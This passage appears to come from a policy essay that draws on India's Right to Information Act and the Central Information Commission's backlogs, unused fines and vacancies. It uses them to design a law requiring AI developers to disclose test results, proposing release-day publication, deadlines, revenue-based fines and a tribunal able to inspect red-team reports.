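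The group estimates that commissions failed to impose a fine in 98% of the cases where they could have. It extrapolated this figure from an older sample, published in 2017, in which 59% of orders recorded at least one violation. Some of the officers responsible may have had a good excuse. But even if only a tenth of decisions involved a punishable violation, commissions would have fined about one offender in eight.

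Most commissioners are retired government officials, and the study suggests that they are reluctant to fine former colleagues. This is plausible, but the study does not compare their record with that of commissioners from other backgrounds. It also argues that more fines would reduce wrongful refusals and therefore appeals. Chhattisgarh's commission is a partial counterexample, because it imposed fines in 14% of its decisions, the highest rate in the country, and still had one of the longest queues. It had only one or two commissioners, so fines may have deterred some officials without making up for the lack of staff.

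The CIC's records of fines are unreliable. The Wire (2026) reports that the CIC's annual report for 2024–25 gives total penalties of Rs 1.56 lakh, but its detailed tables add up to only Rs 453 collected and include penalties of Rs 1 and Rs 2. Since fines accrue at Rs 250 a day, these entries are probably mistakes. The CIC also told Satark Nagrik Sangathan that it does not count how often it recommends discipline, although the Act requires it to include those details in its annual report.

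### Vacancies and waiting times

The CIC began October 2025 with two of a possible eleven commissioners. The chief's post had fallen vacant for the seventh time in eleven years, each time because the chief retired on a date the government knew in advance. Two state commissions had no commissioners, and Jharkhand's had been empty since May 2020.

The government then filled every post at the CIC, but the backlog kept growing. The CIC had 24,102 pending cases in June 2025 and 40,083 on 12 August 2026, when The Wire (2026) checked its website. It had received 20,163 appeals that year and cleared 11,903. The CIC's norm is 3,200 cases a year for each commissioner. If all eleven had met it, they would have decided about 20,500 cases from January to July, roughly the number of appeals received. At their actual pace, clearing the pending appeals alone would take about 21 months.

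Across the country, 28 commissions had 385,000 pending cases on 30 June 2026, according to a report on the group's latest study in the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026). The total a year earlier was about 414,000, but that covered 29 commissions. The estimated wait for a new case was 19 years and 8 months in Tripura and 18 years in Chhattisgarh. The group calculates these waits by dividing the backlog by the past year's rate of decisions, so they would fall quickly if a commission got more staff.

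Odisha's commission cut its backlog from 22,611 cases to 9,688 after the state appointed a new chief and three commissioners, Sambad English reports. Some of that drop may not be due to faster hearings, because in June 2025 the commission decided to close 6,000 old cases unless the requesters said they wanted to continue.

A backlog can also look smaller because a commission never registered some appeals. The CIC sent back 14,603 cases without an order in the year to June 2026. The group's founder, Anjali Bhardwaj, said commissions return appeals even for minor defects such as missing page numbers. In 2024, nearly 95% of the cases the CIC returned were not resubmitted.

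The CIC has no deadline for its decisions, which Satark Nagrik Sangathan attributes to an apparent error as the bill went through Parliament. High Courts in Calcutta and Karnataka have held that 45 days is a reasonable limit, and the Supreme Court said in 2019 that a decision should normally take a few months. The CIC rarely meets either standard, so a deadline alone would probably not be enough.

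Parliament also weakened the commissioners' independence in 2019. The original Act gave them five-year terms and tied the pay of the CIC's members to that of election commissioners. The amendment let the central government set both terms and pay. The government cut the term to three years and gave itself power to relax the new rules for any class of commissioner. There is no direct evidence that commissioners have since favoured the government, but a commissioner who hopes for another public post has a reason not to offend it.

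### Two requests timed against AI releases

Two requests that the Central Information Commission decided in November 2026 show which steps take time. In *Kiran Kumar Nayak vs Prime Minister's Office* (2026), Nayak had asked the Prime Minister's Office about several areas of government policy, including AI. In *Ajit Hariram Lakhani vs Supreme Court Of India* (2026), Lakhani had asked for letters in which the Supreme Court's registry told High Courts to comply with a 2015 judgment.

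| Step | Nayak | Lakhani |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 25 June 2025 | 28 August 2024 |
| Officer's reply | 14 July 2025 (day 19) | 9 September 2024 (day 12) |
| First appeal | 14 July 2025 (day 19) | 23 September 2024 (day 26) |
| Decision on first appeal | 4 August 2025 (day 40) | 21 October 2024 (day 54) |
| Appeal to the CIC | 6 August 2025 (day 42) | 16 January 2025 (day 141) |
| CIC hearing | 3 November 2026 (day 496) | 17 August 2026 (day 719) |
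| CIC decision | 3 November 2026 (day 496) | 6 November 2026 (day 800) |

Both officers and the officials who heard the first appeals replied within the thirty-day limit. Nayak's case then spent 454 days at the CIC, or 92% of its total time. Lakhani's spent 659 days there, though he had also taken 87 days to file his second appeal. The CIC did not send the notice registering that appeal until February 2026, more than a year after he filed it.

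Anthropic released at least five sets of large models while Nayak waited and at least eight while Lakhani waited. The table leaves out the company's small Haiku models and several releases from 2026.

| Anthropic models | Date | Days after Nayak's request | Days after Lakhani's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | Before it | 55 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Before it | 180 |
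| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | Before it | 267 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 41 | 342 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 96 | 397 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 152 | 453 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 225 | 526 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 433 | 734 |

If the CIC had decided each appeal within 45 days, Nayak would have had his decision on day 87, after one of the releases listed in the table, and Lakhani would have had his on day 186, after two. Most of the problem is therefore the wait at the tribunal rather than the right to appeal.

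A test report disclosed after 800 days comes too late to help anyone decide whether to adopt the model when it was released, or to help a regulator intervene before the next release. It can still be useful to customers still using the model and to researchers who want to check the developer's earlier predictions.

### Burdens on officials and requesters

An officer may also have to deal with requests as broad as Nayak's, which had seven parts, on subjects from clean air and tax relief to officials' hidden property and the Central Information Commission's (CIC's) 2013 order on political parties. The Prime Minister's Office told him to apply separately to the authorities that held the information. In October 2026, the CIC's *Radha Raman Tripathy vs Chief Commissioner Of Income Tax (Cca)* (2026) dealt with 26 complaints from one person against one tax office. The number alone does not prove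 abuse, since an office may have wrongly refused every request.

Odisha's commission has alleged more serious misconduct. OrissaPOST reports that the commission began a drive against people who use fake poverty cards to avoid fees and file hundreds of applications on the same subjects. The commission referred one applicant to the police for allegedly demanding a bribe to withdraw a request.

The Supreme Court went further in June 2026, when it refused bail before arrest to the activist Rakesh Kumar Behl and an associate in a case about road construction in Punjab. Business Today's *RTI activism a new business!* (2026) reports that the judges questioned the men's authority to monitor the work and said that RTI activism had become a new business. Although the Act does not let citizens supervise a building site, any citizen can use it to ask for the contract without giving a reason. The remark,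 made in a bail case, did not change anyone's rights under the Act, but a judge's suspicion of activists in general could encourage officers to refuse legitimate requests.

The Indian Act has no exemption for vexatious requests. Britain's has one, and it also lets a central government department refuse a request that would take more than 24 hours of work, or £600 at the rate set in the rules. Checking all 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's cybersecurity review for dangerous details would take an employee about 2,350 hours at one minute each, or more than a year of full-time work. A law on AI testing needs some limit of this kind, especially because language models make it easy to write hundreds of requests. The limit should depend on the work a request requires, not the requester's reputation. It should also exclude time spent searching badly organised files, because otherwise a developer could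 refuse requests on the grounds that its own files were disorganised.

Requesters can face violence. In July 2010 a gunman killed Amit Jethwa outside the Gujarat High Court, after Jethwa had used RTI requests to investigate illegal mining near the Gir forest. A trial court convicted seven people in 2019, including a former member of Parliament, but the High Court acquitted them in 2024. The Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative has collected reports of about a hundred killings of people who used the Act, though the motive is not always clear from press reports.

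Someone who asks an AI developer for test results is less likely to be attacked than a villager who exposes a local mining business. But a researcher might still fear losing access to the developer's models, and an employee might fear losing their job. The law could let people apply through a lawyer or an organisation, and forbid the regulator from telling the developer who asked. This secrecy would make it hard for a developer to show that a competitor was behind a flood of requests, so the regulator would have to watch for that itself.

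### Deadlines for disputes over coverage

Delhi's electricity distributors and the National Stock Exchange obtained stays in 2007 and were still disputing whether the Act covered them in 2026. A law on AI testing could give the regulator thirty days to decide whether it covers a developer, and the tribunal sixty days to hear an appeal. Any stay could expire after six months unless a judge renewed it with written reasons. With these limits, a company would gain much less from a weak argument that the law doesn't cover it.

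Short deadlines risk bad decisions, particularly if coverage depends on control or funding, which take time to prove. They work better when coverage depends on computing power and revenue, because the developer already has those figures and the regulator can demand them.

Automatic expiry can also leave a litigant without protection because of the court's own delay. In 2018 India's Supreme Court ruled that stays of trials would lapse after six months unless a court extended them. It overturned that rule in 2024, partly for this reason. A drafter could instead require the court to review the stay on a fixed date, without ending it automatically. That would be fairer to the company but would depend on judges keeping to the date.

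### Publication at model release

If a developer must publish its main test results on the day it releases a model, nobody has to spend 496 days asking for them. The duty also gives the developer a reason to finish its tests before release.

However, a fixed date can encourage thin reports, because a company in a hurry may publish whatever is ready. The law could require the results and risk assessment at release, and the fuller evaluation reports thirty days later. It would need a separate deadline for powerful models that a company uses only internally, such as sixty days after staff begin using them.

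Publication duties need enforcement too. An earlier national study found that nearly 70% of RTI requests sought information that authorities should already have published. A regulator could check a developer's website on release day much more easily than India can check thousands of government offices, but it would still need the power to fine a company that had not published its report.

### Responsible officers and fines

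A law on AI testing could require each developer to register a senior executive as the responsible officer, and make the chief executive responsible by default. The regulator would then always have someone to summon, unlike the CIC when it dealt with the political parties.

Personal liability can be unfair when the officer does not control the records. A junior employee might be fined for the chief executive's decision, and an officer might release dangerous information to avoid a fine. It would be safer to fine individuals only for deliberate acts, such as destroying records or lying to the tribunal, and to fine the company for delay.

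The company's fine would have to be much larger than India's. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI earns $265, the maximum fine under the RTI Act, in about a sixth of a second. Suppose the law set the fine at 0.01% of annual revenue for each day of delay, for up to 100 days:

| Company's annual revenue | Fine per day | Maximum (1% of revenue) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| $500 million | $50,000 | $5 million |
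| $50 billion | $5 million | $500 million |

A fine based on sales keeps India's 100-day structure and gives companies of very different sizes a similar incentive. It should have a minimum, because a laboratory with no sales would otherwise pay nothing.

Large fines give a company more reason to challenge each one in court, and could make a tribunal hesitate to impose them. India's information commissioners rarely impose even small fines, so a larger maximum might go unused. The law could start the fine automatically when a deadline passes and let the tribunal cancel it for good cause. It should not fine a company merely for losing a reasonable argument about an exemption, or companies would stop raising honest concerns about dangerous material.

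### Disclosure during an appeal

The whole record normally stays secret during an appeal, so a company can benefit from a long case even if it expects to lose. A law could require immediate release of any passage the company does not dispute. It could also require release of disputed passages within fourteen days if the tribunal finds that the likely harm is low, as with test scores for a model already on sale.

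Nobody can undo disclosure, so winning an appeal a month after publication does not protect the company. An early judgment that disclosure would do little harm may also be wrong. The rule should therefore never apply to attack methods, biological test questions or details of unpatched weaknesses. For other material, the company should have a few days to ask a judge for a stay and should have to state the harm it expects.

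This rule would also help decide what happens when the tribunal misses its own deadline. The tribunal's delay could trigger the release of only the low-harm passages of a red-team report. This would give the public some information without the danger of releasing the whole report automatically, and it would reward delay less than keeping everything secret.

### A tribunal that can read the full record

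A tribunal cannot judge a redaction without seeing the redacted text. A tribunal for AI records should therefore have the same legal right to inspect those records that the CIC has to inspect government records. It should also have technical staff who can tell whether disclosing a detail would be dangerous or only embarrassing.

A tribunal that held every large developer's unredacted red-team reports would also be an attractive target for spies. It could reduce that risk by reading the most dangerous records on the developer's premises, on a machine the tribunal controls, and keeping no copy. This would slow inspections, and the tribunal would have to make sure the developer had not altered the files.

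The tribunal's members would need fixed terms that the government cannot shorten and successors chosen before they retire. A levy on developers, with the rate fixed in the statute, could pay for enough staff and protect the budget from ministers who dislike the tribunal's rulings. Because the tribunal would be judging the companies that fund it, it should have no power to negotiate the levy with them. It would supervise perhaps a few dozen developers, so it should receive far fewer appeals than the CIC, but it would need experts whom those developers could hire away at much higher salaries.
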